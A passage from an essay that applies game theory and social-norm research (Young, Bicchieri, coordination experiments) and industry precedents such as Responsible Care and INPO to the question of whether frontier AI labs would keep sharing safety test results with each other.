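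In 2011, Maricopa County in Arizona let restaurants choose whether to have their hygiene grades posted online. Bederson, Jin and colleagues, in *Incomplete Disclosure*, found that restaurants posted a grade after only 58% of subsequent inspections. Restaurants with worse results generally posted less often, but among those with A grades, the better ones posted less often than the weaker ones. The researchers think the best explanation is partly "countersignalling", in which a restaurant shows its confidence by not bothering to prove itself. An AI lab with an excellent reputation might withhold test results for the same reason, and customers would then find it harder to tell whether a lab was confident or hiding poor results.

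Test results for AI models also fail to meet another of the eight assumptions, that results can be ranked on a single scale from good to bad. OpenAI's announcement that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity was a warning, but it also showed customers that the model was extremely capable. A lab may be willing to publish a frightening capability score but much less willing to admit that its safeguards are weak.

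In some industries, a bad result hurts every company. Dranove and Jin use this to explain why no cigarette manufacturer wanted to disclose the long-term harm of smoking, even if its own brand was less harmful than others. Similarly, a lab that publishes a serious failure may lead customers to worry about all frontier models. The labs would then share an interest in silence, and a norm of keeping quiet could be self-enforcing too.

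### Publishing and private sharing

The remaining support is mainly for publishing results. A customer can reward a lab for results the customer can read, but doesn't see a private file sent to a rival. The rival may well suspect that a lab that withholds its results has found something bad. But unlike an apple buyer, the rival isn't paying for the product, so its suspicion doesn't hurt that lab unless the rival also stops sharing.

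Labs could announce that they share results with each other, and customers might take this as a sign of responsibility. But the announcement is informative only if it is harder for careless labs to make than for careful ones. Posner and Rasmusen illustrate this with employers who pay married workers more because marriage signals steadiness. The signal works only if "wild" workers dislike marriage so much that the extra pay wouldn't persuade them to marry. A careless lab can easily announce a sharing agreement, particularly if it shares only its flattering results.

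### Could a customary system card hold things in place?

Young's reference points might be more useful for settling what a report looks like. People use a benchmark partly because it makes a decision easier to reach or justify. The retirement age of 65 became a benchmark through copying. Bismarck's German pension system originally used 70 and later lowered it to 65, and the United States and many European countries adopted features of that system. A lab preparing its first system card could likewise copy the headings, tests and timing that other labs use instead of debating each one.

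This could keep the practice going for a while after the original reason for it had gone, as happened with retirement. Staff would prepare a card because every release has one, and a manager who wanted to skip it would have to explain why. But habit alone is unlikely to outweigh a large private gain, and a custom of publishing a card does little to determine how honest the card has to be.

A customary set of tests would do more, because it would make omissions visible. If every card reported the same ten tests, readers would notice a card with only nine and could reasonably suspect that the missing result was bad. The disclosure argument depends on readers knowing that a result ought to exist, and they would know this from the custom. Unfortunately, a customary set of tests goes out of date much faster than a customary retirement age. Labs have a good reason to replace a test once the strongest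 models all score close to 100% or may have seen the answers in training, and a lab can use the same reason as an excuse to drop a test it did badly on.

### Standards inside a company

Some people would refuse to hide a dangerous result even if nobody could find out. Posner and Rasmusen show how a conscience can also benefit the person who has it. In their example, a job is worth 40 to a young man, and he could steal another 30 from his employer without being caught. His work is worth 50 to the employer, who pays him 40 and so loses 20 if he steals. If the employer can see that the young man's guilt would outweigh the 30, the young man gets the job, doesn't steal, and never feels guilty.

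The labs' payoffs can include a similar internal cost, G, which a lab bears whenever it withholds. In the swap, where seeing a rival's results is worth 4 and sharing costs 1, a lab with a private gain of g should share if it thinks the rival is at least (1 + g - G)/4 likely to share. With a private gain of 4, the thresholds are:

| Internal cost of withholding, G | How likely the rival must be to share |
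|---:|---:|
| 0 | sharing never pays |
| 1 | 100% |
| 3 | 50% |
| 5 | 0% |

An internal penalty of between 1 and 5 for withholding results turns a situation in which sharing is never the better choice into an assurance game. At 5 or above, the lab shares regardless of what it expects its rivals to do, so its sharing isn't a norm in Young's sense.

A company's conscience is that of the people who run it and work there. Founders can make commitments they would be embarrassed to break, and a mission can attract staff who take it seriously. If those staff would resign or protest over a hidden result, even a manager who feels no guilt has a reason to disclose it. This pressure is stronger if staff know about the result. Anthropic has committed to giving summaries of its evaluations to its staff, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*.

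However, these people may not stay. A new chief executive may not feel bound by a founder's promise, and the employees most likely to object may leave, perhaps because of an earlier dispute. *Game-Theoretic Accounts of Social Norms* (Bicchieri and Sontuoso, 2020) describes a simple model by Benjamin and colleagues of how group identity affects a choice. A person chooses a weighted average of their private preference and what their group prescribes. For example, if a manager would like to spend 5 days on testing and their profession expects 15, the manager chooses 13 days when the profession's standard has a weight of 0.8, and 9 days if the weight falls to 0.4.

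Financial pressure can have the same effect without changing anyone's values. With G at 2 and a private gain of 4, a lab shares if it is at least 75% confident that its rival will share. If the lab runs short of money and an early release would help it raise more, the private gain might rise to 6, and it would then withhold however confident it was. Rivals who can see the lab's finances may expect this and withhold first.

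A lab could keep sharing test results for some time after doing so stopped being worthwhile. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on social norms, Bicchieri thinks that people who learn a norm in a small group keep following it by default until the disadvantages clearly outweigh the benefits. A lab's past behaviour would therefore be a poor guide to when it would stop sharing.

### Bicchieri's alternative to Young

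According to Bicchieri, a social norm exists when people prefer to follow a rule provided that they believe enough others follow it and enough others think they ought to follow it. She calls these beliefs empirical and normative expectations. People may comply because they fear a sanction or because they accept others' expectations as legitimate.

Bicchieri argues that when both conditions hold, the norm turns a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. In her formula, a person's utility is their ordinary payoff minus k times the largest loss that breaking the norm causes to anyone who followed it, where k measures how sensitive the person is to the norm. If a lab hides its bad results while its rival reports honestly, the rival gets -1 instead of 3, a loss of 4. With k at 0.5, each lab's utility is 2 less than its ordinary payoff, because the formula applies to the victim as well as the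 offender.

| What the two labs do | Ordinary payoff | Payoff when k is 0.5 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Both share honestly | 3 | 3 |
| This lab shares, the rival withholds | -1 | -3 |
| This lab withholds, the rival shares | 4 | 2 |
| Neither shares | 0 | 0 |

A lab now does better by matching what it expects its rival to do, whether that is being honest or withholding results. To choose honesty, it needs to be at least 75% confident that its rival will be honest too. If a lab cares too little about the norm (k below 0.25), the game remains a prisoner's dilemma.

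This could explain why a lab would reveal bad results even if rivals had no way to respond, which Young's narrow reading could not. His broad reading keeps the payoffs of a single round the same and explains sharing by what rivals will do in later rounds. The two accounts would make different predictions if every lab kept sharing but came to see it as optional. Labs in a dilemma would then lose their reason to share on Bicchieri's account, but on Young's they could continue as long as each expected the others to share and to stop if it stopped.

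Young includes internalised standards in his 2007 list, so he accepts that people feel obligations, but he does not limit norms to moral rules. Bicchieri would probably call a common benchmark format a convention and an obligation to report bad scores a social norm. Her distinction is useful here because the obligation is much harder to sustain than the format.

Experiments suggest that such obligations weaken when people can hide what they do. In a 2010 study by Bicchieri and Chavez, one participant proposed a division of $10 and the other could reject it, leaving both with nothing. Proposers could offer an equal split, keep $8, or let a coin decide between the two. Most participants thought that most others would consider both the equal split and the coin fair. Proposers chose the coin most often when responders could see that they had used it. When responders could not tell a coin toss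 from a deliberate choice, the most common choice was to keep $8. A lab that leaves out two bad scores can hide what it did in much the same way.

People also use one principle as an excuse for not following another. Xiao and Bicchieri gave participants a chance to return money to someone who had trusted them with it. Most did when returning it made the two players' earnings more equal, but most did not when it would have made them less equal. Similarly, a lab could withhold embarrassing safeguard test results on the grounds that publishing them would help attackers. Sometimes this would be true, which makes the excuse harder to challenge.

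### Are customers and journalists enforcers?

There is a good case that customers who leave a lab because it withheld results are enforcers. They are in the same position as the neighbours in Panther's example, who avoid a man for not repaying a friend. The lab loses money whether a regulator fines it or a thousand customers cancel, and it may fear the customers more. If labs keep sharing because of how customers would react, the norm has an enforcer.

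The case against depends on why the customers leave. Posner and Rasmusen describe "informational sanctions", where breaking a rule reveals something about a person that makes others avoid them. People who impose these sanctions benefit from doing so, because they avoid a bad partner. An employer who turns down an applicant for wearing casual clothes to an interview need not care about enforcing a dress code. Similarly, a bank that drops an AI model because the missing results make it look unsafe is buying more carefully. It would do so even if no sharing norm existed, and nobody has to persuade it to punish the lab.

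Investors who sell because they expect lawsuits are also looking after themselves. Employees are harder to classify because they are part of the lab, and one who resigns may be acting on a standard the lab once held. Journalists mostly provide the information that lets others react. Customers who give up the best model on the market to protest against secrecy, however, are making a sacrifice to uphold a rule, so they do seem to be enforcers.

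Young's definition works whether or not audiences count as enforcers, because he counts duelling as a norm even though duellists feared the contempt of bystanders. But the argument that audiences are not enforcers helps little with private sharing between rivals. Most customers would never learn that a lab had stopped sending its results to a competitor, and those who did would have no selfish reason to mind unless they took it as a sign of wider secrecy.

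## Whether the norm would survive shocks and newcomers

A lab that intends to share its test results may still sometimes fail to. Its lawyers may be slow, a new manager may not know about the practice, or the chance to release early may be too tempting. Its rivals then have to guess what it will do next time. Young's evolutionary model covers how a group responds to such lapses and whether the norm survives them.

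### How a group settles on a norm

In Young's 2007 version, members of a large population pair up at random each period and play a coordination game. Each person usually chooses the best response to what the population did in the previous period, as though people will keep behaving that way. Sometimes they repeat their own last choice out of inertia, and occasionally they choose at random. In other versions, people remember several periods but see only a sample of what happened in them.

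If nobody made mistakes, a population in which everyone shared or everyone withheld would stay that way forever. Once people make mistakes, neither state is permanent. Occasionally, enough people err at the same time that the other choice becomes the best response for everyone else, and the population switches quickly, which Young calls tipping. A state is stochastically stable if the population spends almost all its time there in the long run when mistakes are rare. In simple games, the stochastically stable state is the one that takes more simultaneous mistakes to leave.

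Young illustrates this with two commodities that people might use as money. Each has value *a* as a means of exchange, but only if both traders use it. Each also has value *b* as jewellery, whatever anyone else does. The numbers below are made up.

| Commodity | As money, a | As jewellery, b | If everyone uses it, a + b | a + 2b |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Coins | 6 | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| Beads | 2 | 4 | 6 | 10 |

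In Young's model, the population ends up using the commodity with the highest a + 2b, which here is beads, even though everyone would be better off using coins.

The formula counts b twice because a trader who thinks the other is equally likely to choose either commodity gets b for certain but a only half the time. The expected payoff is 1 + 3 = 4 for coins and 4 + 1 = 5 for beads, and doubling each sum gives a + 2b. Game theorists call such a trader's better option risk-dominant. A population tips more easily towards the risk-dominant option than away from it, because people switch to it even when they expect fewer than half of the others to use it.

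If neither commodity had value as jewellery, the population would end up with the one that worked better as money. Common test formats are similar, because nearly all the benefit comes from using the same one. Labs that tried different benchmarks and copied what worked would therefore tend to settle on a good one.

### Three ranges for the private gain

Sharing itself looks less like pure coordination. In the swap where only labs that share receive results, a lab that shares gains 4 from seeing a rival's results, but only if the rival shares too, so a is 4. Preparing and revealing its own results lowers a lab's payoff by 1 whatever the rival does, so b is -1. For withholding, a is 0 and b is the private gain, g. Young's jewellery values are all positive, but the rule also works with a negative b, because adding the same number to every payoff would not change anyone's choice.

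Sharing therefore scores 4 - 2 = 2, and withholding scores 2g. This divides the possible private gains into three ranges.

| Private gain, g | Is sharing an equilibrium? | Where the group spends most of its time |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Yes | Sharing |
| Between 1 and 3 | Yes | Withholding |
| Above 3 | No | Withholding |

In the middle range, where g is 2, both labs prefer the norm, but to share its results each needs to be at least 75% confident that its rival will do the same, as the earlier table of thresholds shows. A few lapses could reduce a lab's confidence below 75%, and restoring it would take a long run of sharing by its rival.

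Suppose ten labs play the swap and each responds to what the whole group did in the last round. The table shows how many labs must err at once to make the others switch strategies.

| Private gain, g | Confidence needed to share | Mistakes that end sharing | Mistakes that start sharing |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 25% | 8 | 3 |
| 1 | 50% | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 75% | 3 | 8 |
| 2.8 | 95% | 1 | 10 |

If each lab has a 5% chance of making the wrong choice in any round, three or more of the ten will err in the same round about once in 87 rounds. Eight or more will do so about once in 620 million rounds. So when g is 2, the group could easily lose the norm by accident but would almost never regain it that way.

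Those figures apply when all mistakes are equally likely. Young also describes a version in which people make a mistake less often the more they lose by it. This makes the imbalance worse, because a lab that withholds while everyone else shares loses only 1 when g is 2, whereas a lab that shares while everyone else withholds loses 3.

The rule also suggests that labs wanting a durable norm might do better to make sharing easier and safer, for example with a standard legal agreement, than to put more information into each file. If results are worth v and sharing them lowers a lab's payoff by c, sharing is an equilibrium when g is below v - c, but it is favoured in the long run only when g is below v/2 - c. With v at 4, reducing c from 1 to 0.5 raises the second limit from 1 to 1.5, while increasing v by 0.5 raises it only to 1.25.

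The same reasoning applies to the terms of sharing. In Young's example, a principal and an agent must choose the same one of three contracts or get nothing. The first gives the principal 5 and the agent 1, the second gives them 3 each, and the third gives the principal 1 and the agent 5. In his model, the equal contract is the most likely custom in the long run. If either unequal contract is customary, the side that gets 1 will abandon it once more than a sixth of the other side mistakenly proposes the opposite extreme. Dislodging the equal contract takes mistakes by more than three-eighths of one side. A leading lab might prefer to swap brief verdicts and a lab further behind might prefer full results, so terms in between would probably last longer than the terms either lab prefers.

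### How long is the long run?

A norm that fails in the long run may still last long enough to be useful. If the ten labs play a round every two months, 87 rounds take more than 14 years, and the race may be over by then. But when g is 2.8, one mistake is enough to tip the group, and at least one of the ten labs will err in 40% of rounds.

Young acknowledges that his models do not directly show how quickly a group will reach a norm, because that depends on how often people depart from their best response. He reports an experiment by Edoardo Gallo in which six buyers repeatedly divided 17 tokens with a seller played by a computer. In 11 of 13 trials, at least five of the buyers came to demand the same number of tokens for at least four rounds in a row. This took 33 rounds on average, which would be five and a half years at one round every two months.

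Gallo also varied how much the buyers knew about the seller's past demands. Buyers who mostly saw small samples ended up demanding about 10% less than buyers who saw larger ones. This fits Young's theory, in which someone with only a few observations lowers their expectations after one or two bad ones. Frontier labs would also have small samples. If a rival has shared its results in three of four exchanges, the lab has seen it share 75% of the time, which is only just enough when g is 2.

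The calculation also assumes that labs lapse independently, but their lapses are likely to coincide because the same event can tempt several labs at once. A rival's surprise launch, for instance, might make all the others want to release sooner. Three labs out of ten would then withhold results in the same round far more often than once in 87.

### Few labs, each thinking ahead

The rest of the model fits frontier labs less well. Young assumes that the population is large enough for one person's choice to have little effect on the others, and that people respond to what they have seen without trying to influence what happens next. But there are only a few frontier labs, and each is large and employs people to anticipate what its rivals will do.

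A smaller group of labs is easier to tip in either direction. With five labs instead of ten, a private gain of 2 and the same 5% error rate, two mistakes in the same round are enough to end sharing, which happens about once in 44 rounds. Four are enough to start it, which happens about once in 33,000 rounds, compared with once in 620 million with ten labs. That is still far too rare to wait for, but labs can also start sharing deliberately.

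Young makes an exception for small, close-knit groups such as villages and small professional organisations, where one person may be able to steer everyone towards a new norm fairly quickly, especially someone well placed to set a public example. He calls such people "norm entrepreneurs" and says they can gain status if the norm benefits the group. They also have a lot to lose if they fail, like the French legislators for whom refusing a duel was too risky.

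A lab could play this role by sharing before its rivals do. Suppose there are two labs, g is 2, and neither shares. The lab that goes first gets -1 instead of 2, so it loses 3 in each round until its rival joins in. If the rival judges by the last four rounds and must see sharing in three of them before it shares too, the first lab loses 9 in total. Once both share, the first lab gets 3 instead of 2, so it takes nine more rounds, or 18 months, to recover the loss. A patient lab might accept that, but only if it was fairly sure the rival would follow.

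Looking ahead also changes how much confidence a lab needs. One of the repeated games described earlier required only 10% confidence, which makes conditional sharing risk-dominant there even though a single round is a prisoner's dilemma. However, a lab that thinks ahead may see that its rivals are close to giving up, and withhold first. The three ranges therefore apply best to labs that react to the last few rounds without planning ahead. A company under pressure to release a model may behave this way.

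### How people reach a convention, and how they leave it

Experiments support the claim that people can reach a convention without anyone directing them. For *The Spontaneous Emergence of Conventions*, Centola and Baronchelli (2015) recruited participants online in groups of 24, 48 or 96 and showed everyone in a group the same picture of a face. In each round, two participants separately suggested a name for it. Each earned 50 cents if the names matched and lost 25 cents if they didn't. Participants saw only their partner's answer and did not know how many people were playing.

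When anyone could meet anyone, a single name spread to more than 60% of a 24-person group by round 12, and to everyone between rounds 20 and 22. Groups of 48 also agreed on one name, as did the group of 96. When each participant could meet only the same four neighbours, no name spread to the whole group in 25 rounds. Several local names stayed in use, and on average about a third of the group used the most popular one.

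Frontier labs are few enough for each to deal with all the others, which favours a single convention. But if American and Chinese labs each dealt mainly with labs from their own country, the two groups might settle on different test formats and have little reason to change. The experiment is weaker evidence on whether labs would share bad results, because its players had nothing to gain by preferring one name for the face over another, whereas a lab might gain by withholding a bad result.

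In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), Centola, Becker and colleagues used the same game to study how a convention ends. They put 194 participants into ten groups of 20 to 30 people and let each group settle on a name. They then added confederates who always used a different name. These committed minorities made up less than 25% of the population in five groups and 25% or more in the other five.

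All five smaller minorities failed, and by the final round an average of only 6% of the other participants were using the new name. All five larger minorities won over a majority, and those that made up 25% to 27% of the group persuaded between 72% and 100% of the rest. In one pair of groups, a single extra confederate made the difference between failure and success.

A quarter was enough because participants knew only what their own recent partners had said. If they had known what the whole group was doing, they would have stuck with the majority. Their choices suggested that they drew on roughly their last 9 to 13 meetings. If 25% of people use the new name, there is about a 1.4% chance that most of someone's last 12 partners used it. If 15% do, the chance is about 0.07%. With the larger minority, a few participants switch by chance, which makes the new name more common and leads others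 to switch too.

Centola and colleagues warn that 25% is not a universal threshold. In their model, the minority has to be larger when people have longer memories, although it stays well below half. For the labs, the threshold would also depend on the private gain, g. If labs had complete information, the share of withholders would need to exceed 75% to end sharing when g is 0, but only 25% when g is 2. With incomplete information, a smaller share might be enough.

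### When the weakest member sets the payoff

Groups find it much harder to coordinate if one careless member can spoil the result for everyone. The standard evidence is in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990). *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991) gives the details. Each participant chose an effort level from 1 to 7 and earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest effort in the group, minus 10 cents times their own.

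Everyone choosing 7 was an equilibrium in which each person earned $1.30, the most anyone could get. Each earned 70 cents if everyone chose 1, but someone who chose 7 earned only 10 cents if one other person in the group chose 1.

Even so, in groups of 14 to 16 people, 72% of participants dropped to an effort of 1 within ten rounds. Fixed pairs playing for the same payoffs did much better, with 90% of participants reaching an effort of 7 within seven rounds. When participants changed partners every round, effort followed no clear trend. Group size and keeping the same partner both seem to matter.

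A simplified choice between 7 and 1 shows why group size is a problem. Choosing 7 is worthwhile only if there is at least a 50% chance that everyone else will choose 7 too. A single partner must therefore be at least 50% likely to choose 7, while each of four others must be about 84% likely, and each of 15 others about 95%. A handful of frontier labs would need less confidence in each other than a large group, but considerably more than a pair.

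One treatment is particularly relevant to labs that form a norm while the private gain is small. After the large groups had sunk towards the lowest effort, the experimenters made effort free. In the first round, 84% of participants chose 7, and by the fifth, 96% did. When the experimenters brought back the original payoffs, 84% of participants were choosing 1 within five rounds. Seeing nearly everyone cooperate had not kept them cooperating once effort was costly again.

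Sharing test results is only partly a weakest-link game, because a lab can still learn from three rivals if a fourth withholds. The weakest-link comparison applies better to a disaster that would hurt every lab, since the lab that tested least carefully might cause it. In related experiments that Crawford describes, earnings depended on the group's median effort instead of its lowest. Groups of nine settled at whatever median they had started with, and one careless person could not pull everyone down. If sharing works more like this, the standard labs set in the first few rounds could last a long time.

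### A newcomer that never joined

A new lab may reach the frontier without ever having agreed to share. Suppose four labs already share and a fifth appears that does not. If each lab makes a single decision for all its rivals, as it would when everyone receives the same file, three of an established lab's four rivals now share. That is 75%, exactly the confidence the lab needs when g is 2. If a second newcomer also withholds, only three of five rivals share, or 60%, and the norm collapses even though none of the original labs had broken it.

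The four original labs can avoid this by sharing only with each other. The newcomer then receives nothing, and their exchanges are worth as much as before. But they can still lose customers to the newcomer. If a lab spends a week preparing results to share and the newcomer releases its model without that delay, the lab loses customers by sharing, whatever the other three do. If this raises c from 1 to 2, sharing is an equilibrium only when g is below 2, and it is no longer the long-run favourite for any positive g.

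Experiments give some support for admitting newcomers gradually. Weber (2006), in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, notes that groups that start out large never coordinate efficiently in the minimum-effort game, but he found that experimenters could create a large, efficient group by starting with a small one and adding people who knew its history. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2017), in *Efficient Large‐Size Coordination via Voluntary Group Formation*, let participants leave and merge groups in a similar game where larger groups could earn more. Most communities ended up with large, efficient groups. Small seed groups seemed to establish a norm of maximum effort and enough trust not to panic at an occasional dip, and people who doubted the norm at first eventually followed it.

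This suggests that two or three labs should start sharing on their own, build up a record, and show it to each lab that wants to join. The main weakness of the comparison is that newcomers to an efficient group in these games would reduce their own earnings too by choosing low effort. A new lab that badly needs customers might have a private gain above 3, and then sharing would not be its best choice in a single round, however good the record it was shown. The established labs may also not want it to join if its models are too far behind theirs for its results to be useful.

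### Lowering the standard a little at a time

The analysis so far covers only labs that either share or withhold their results, but a lab can also send slightly less than it did last time, and its rivals can do the same. If every lab sends 95% as much useful detail as it received in the previous round, the files contain about 60% of the original detail after ten rounds and 36% after twenty. A rival that would stop sharing after a sudden 20% drop never sees one, because each drop is only 5%, and the labs may still believe they are following the norm.

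*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI companies are prone to this sort of drift. The term "normalization of deviance" comes from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986, killing its crew of seven. For years, engineers had recorded erosion in the seals of the shuttle's rocket boosters. But each safe return made the erosion seem more acceptable, until those who wanted to delay a launch had to prove that it was unsafe. The night before the disaster, engineers argued against launching in the cold, and managers overruled them.

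Barkett and colleagues attribute such drift to four causes: pressure to deliver makes caution look like an obstacle, people treat past success as proof of safety, warnings get lost between departments, and outside overseers become too close to the organisation they oversee. Nobody has to decide to break a rule for this to happen. A lab might skip a slow test to meet a deadline, see no harm follow, and so skip it again for the next release. Rivals who notice that the test is missing from the lab's shared results might reasonably conclude that it was optional.

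Young's model helps explain how labs could keep the norm from gradually weakening. In his analysis of crop shares, a landowner and tenant benefit from following custom only if they follow it exactly. A 48% share brings none of the benefit of the customary 50%, because everyone can see that it departs from custom. An agreement to send the complete results of ten named tests is similarly clear, whereas labs can keep reinterpreting an agreement to share "adequate detail". But even a list of named tests can weaken each time labs replace an outdated test.

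The evidence that AI companies are already drifting is thin. Barkett and colleagues chose three well-documented disasters (Challenger, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes) to show how drift works, and they acknowledge that these cases do not show how often drift ends in failure. They also acknowledge that a company might revise its safety policies because it has learned something. AI companies are more aware of these risks than NASA or Boeing were at a comparable stage, although awareness may not be enough.

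One proposed way to tell drift from learning is to compare the dates of policy changes with those of other events. Changes should follow new safety information if companies are learning. If standards are drifting, they should follow competitive events, and the language should become more permissive. Labs in a sharing arrangement could check each other's files in the same way. If a lab drops a test soon after researchers find a flaw in it, there is probably no cause for concern, but the other labs should ask why if the test disappears the week after a rival's launch.

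## How other industries shared safety information without sanctions

Chemical companies, nuclear plant operators, banks and airlines have had reasons to hide safety problems from each other, and each industry has set up an arrangement to counter this. The chemical industry's arrangement comes closest to a norm without an enforcer, because for more than a decade nobody penalised the companies that ignored it.

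### Chemicals: a code without penalties

In December 1984, gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. The accident damaged the whole chemical industry's reputation. In 1989 the industry's main American trade association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, created the Responsible Care programme and required every member to adopt it.

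The programme listed more than 100 management practices but set no targets for results. A company had to keep reducing waste but chose by how much, and could in principle comply by using less office paper. Each company graded its own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. The association could expel a persistent offender, but for at least the first decade it never did. It took what one board member called a "velvet glove, but no iron fist" approach, relying on leading companies to embarrass the laggards.

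King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether this was enough. They used the toxic emissions that 3,606 facilities, belonging to about 1,500 firms, reported to the US government between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol, and compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business.

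Firms with higher emissions than their peers were more likely to be members when the programme began, and King and Lenox found no evidence that members improved faster than non-members afterwards. In their simpler regressions, members improved more slowly. That difference was no longer significant when they compared each firm only with itself over time, but this comparison relies on the few firms that joined or left. The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so a member could point to lower emissions without having done more than other firms.

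Careless firms also benefited from membership. After an accident, they could say they had followed accepted practice, and outsiders could not easily check.

Later researchers tried to correct for the fact that firms choose whether to join. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and used facts about a firm's other plants to predict whether it would join. For example, local pressure on a plant in New Jersey might push its owner into the programme without directly affecting emissions at the owner's plant in Louisiana. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. An earlier version of the paper, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, found increases of 7% to 9% in the pollution intensity of air emissions, and only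 in some models. The evidence that the programme failed to reduce pollution is therefore stronger than the evidence that it made pollution worse.

The same two researchers got the opposite result for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimated that membership prevented about 3 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. When they matched members with similar non-members, they still estimated a reduction, but it was less than a quarter as large.

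One possible explanation is that accidents are expensive for the company that has them. Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that the average accident in their sample cut the responsible firm's share price by about 1.4%, and an employee's death cut it by another 2.6%. A firm that already wanted to prevent accidents could use the programme's advice without anyone forcing it to. It may have had much less to gain from reducing routine pollution.

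From 2005 the association required members to have outside auditors certify their compliance. This should have helped if the main problem was that nobody could detect defectors. But *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no discernible average effect on emissions at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years. Neither result rules out a small benefit.

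An auditor can confirm that a company has a pollution programme without confirming that it pollutes less. Similarly, an auditor could confirm that a lab sent a file of test results even if the lab had left out its worst ones. Detecting a breach also matters only if somebody acts on it. King later argued, in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that effective programmes need impartial checks but also use pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation to discipline members.

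### Does one company's accident hurt the rest?

A lab that expects to lose from a rival's accident (the expected loss s in the earlier payoffs) has a reason to keep its rivals informed. Barnett and King measured a similar loss in the chemical industry. They tracked how the share prices of other firms with chemical operations moved in the five days after each of 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000. Accidents lowered other firms' share prices more after Bhopal than before it, but the effect shrank once Responsible Care had begun.

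An accident or recall at one company can hurt its rivals, even though they might be expected to gain by picking up its customers. Barnett and King also cite a 1985 study of product recalls, in which a drug recall lowered the value of 50 rival companies by 1%. When Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more than the company making the recall. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, expects an AI equivalent of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident to damage the reputation of the whole AI industry. He works for an AI insurance company, which would benefit if developers took that risk seriously.

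A shared reputation gives companies a reason to work together, but not necessarily on safety. Responsible Care seems to have reduced the harm that accidents did to other companies without reducing members' pollution. King and Lenox compare a shared reputation with a shared fish stock. Overfishing depletes the stock whatever the public believes, but a trade association worried about its industry's reputation can try to change what people believe instead of improving safety. Labs that feared a public backlash might therefore cooperate on reassuring statements and still keep their worst test results from each other.

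### Nuclear power: an enforcer that the industry built

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 led American nuclear operators to create the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its founding chairman said the accident had made the operators realise that "each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee". Every company licensed to build or run a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has belonged to INPO continuously, and it now has 22 members.

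INPO describes its methods in a chapter of the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026) from the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). When something goes wrong at a plant, the operator must send INPO a record of it, within six business days in the most urgent cases. INPO looks for lessons that apply to other plants and circulates them. Members must act on the recommendations in its two most serious kinds of report, and INPO later visits to check whether they did.

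INPO reviewers visit each nuclear plant about every two years. The teams include staff from other plants, who watch operators handle simulated emergencies. Each team scores the plant from 1 to 5 and reports the score to the company's chief executive. INPO expected member companies to lend it about 650 people for short assignments like these in 2025. An experienced engineer from another plant is hard to fool, so a plant that failed to report a problem would be much more likely to be caught than an AI lab that left two bad scores out of the test results it shared.

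A plant that does badly also faces consequences. Its INPO score affects its insurance rates, and the industry's mutual insurer receives the full evaluation reports. INPO can complain to a company's board and suspend the company's membership. If INPO learns that a plant has broken federal rules, it must make sure someone tells the NRC. King and Lenox write that INPO had twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown.

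INPO is therefore not an example of a norm without an enforcer. It belongs to its members, whose chief executives sit on its board, but they have given it the power to penalise them. It also has the backing of a regulator, which the political scientist Joseph Rees calls the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) reports that a commission considered a similar body for the oil industry after the Deepwater Horizon spill, and that the commission's co-chairman said the body would be in addition to strong federal regulation.

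INPO still offers some support for the broad reading of Young, on which rivals' responses help to sustain a norm. Jack Devanney, a blogger who admires INPO, points out that no law or executive order created it. The operators set up an enforcer because each was afraid of what the others might do. Devanney says this fear was so strong because the plants in effect insure each other under the Price-Anderson Act, so a serious accident at one would cost all of them money and damage public trust in them.

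Nuclear utilities also had little to gain by withholding safety information. When INPO began, regulation kept most of them from competing for customers, so a plant that hid a faulty valve might save on repairs and avoid embarrassment, but it would not win customers from its neighbours. Some utilities now compete, and INPO reports that they still share operating experience. They don't share power market data, and INPO expects them not to use what they learn from INPO for competitive advantage.

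Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other*, judged INPO a success, and American plants now run far more reliably than they did in 1979. But researchers can't easily tell how much of this is due to INPO. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that in concentrated industries almost every firm tends to join such a programme at the same time, which leaves no outsiders to compare the members with. The NRC also inspected the same plants throughout.

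### Cybersecurity: why a company might share less than it learns

Banks and other companies can help each other by reporting how attackers got into their systems. A presidential directive in 1998 encouraged American industries to set up Information Sharing and Analysis Centers for this purpose. *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) examines whether companies would contribute honestly to such a centre.

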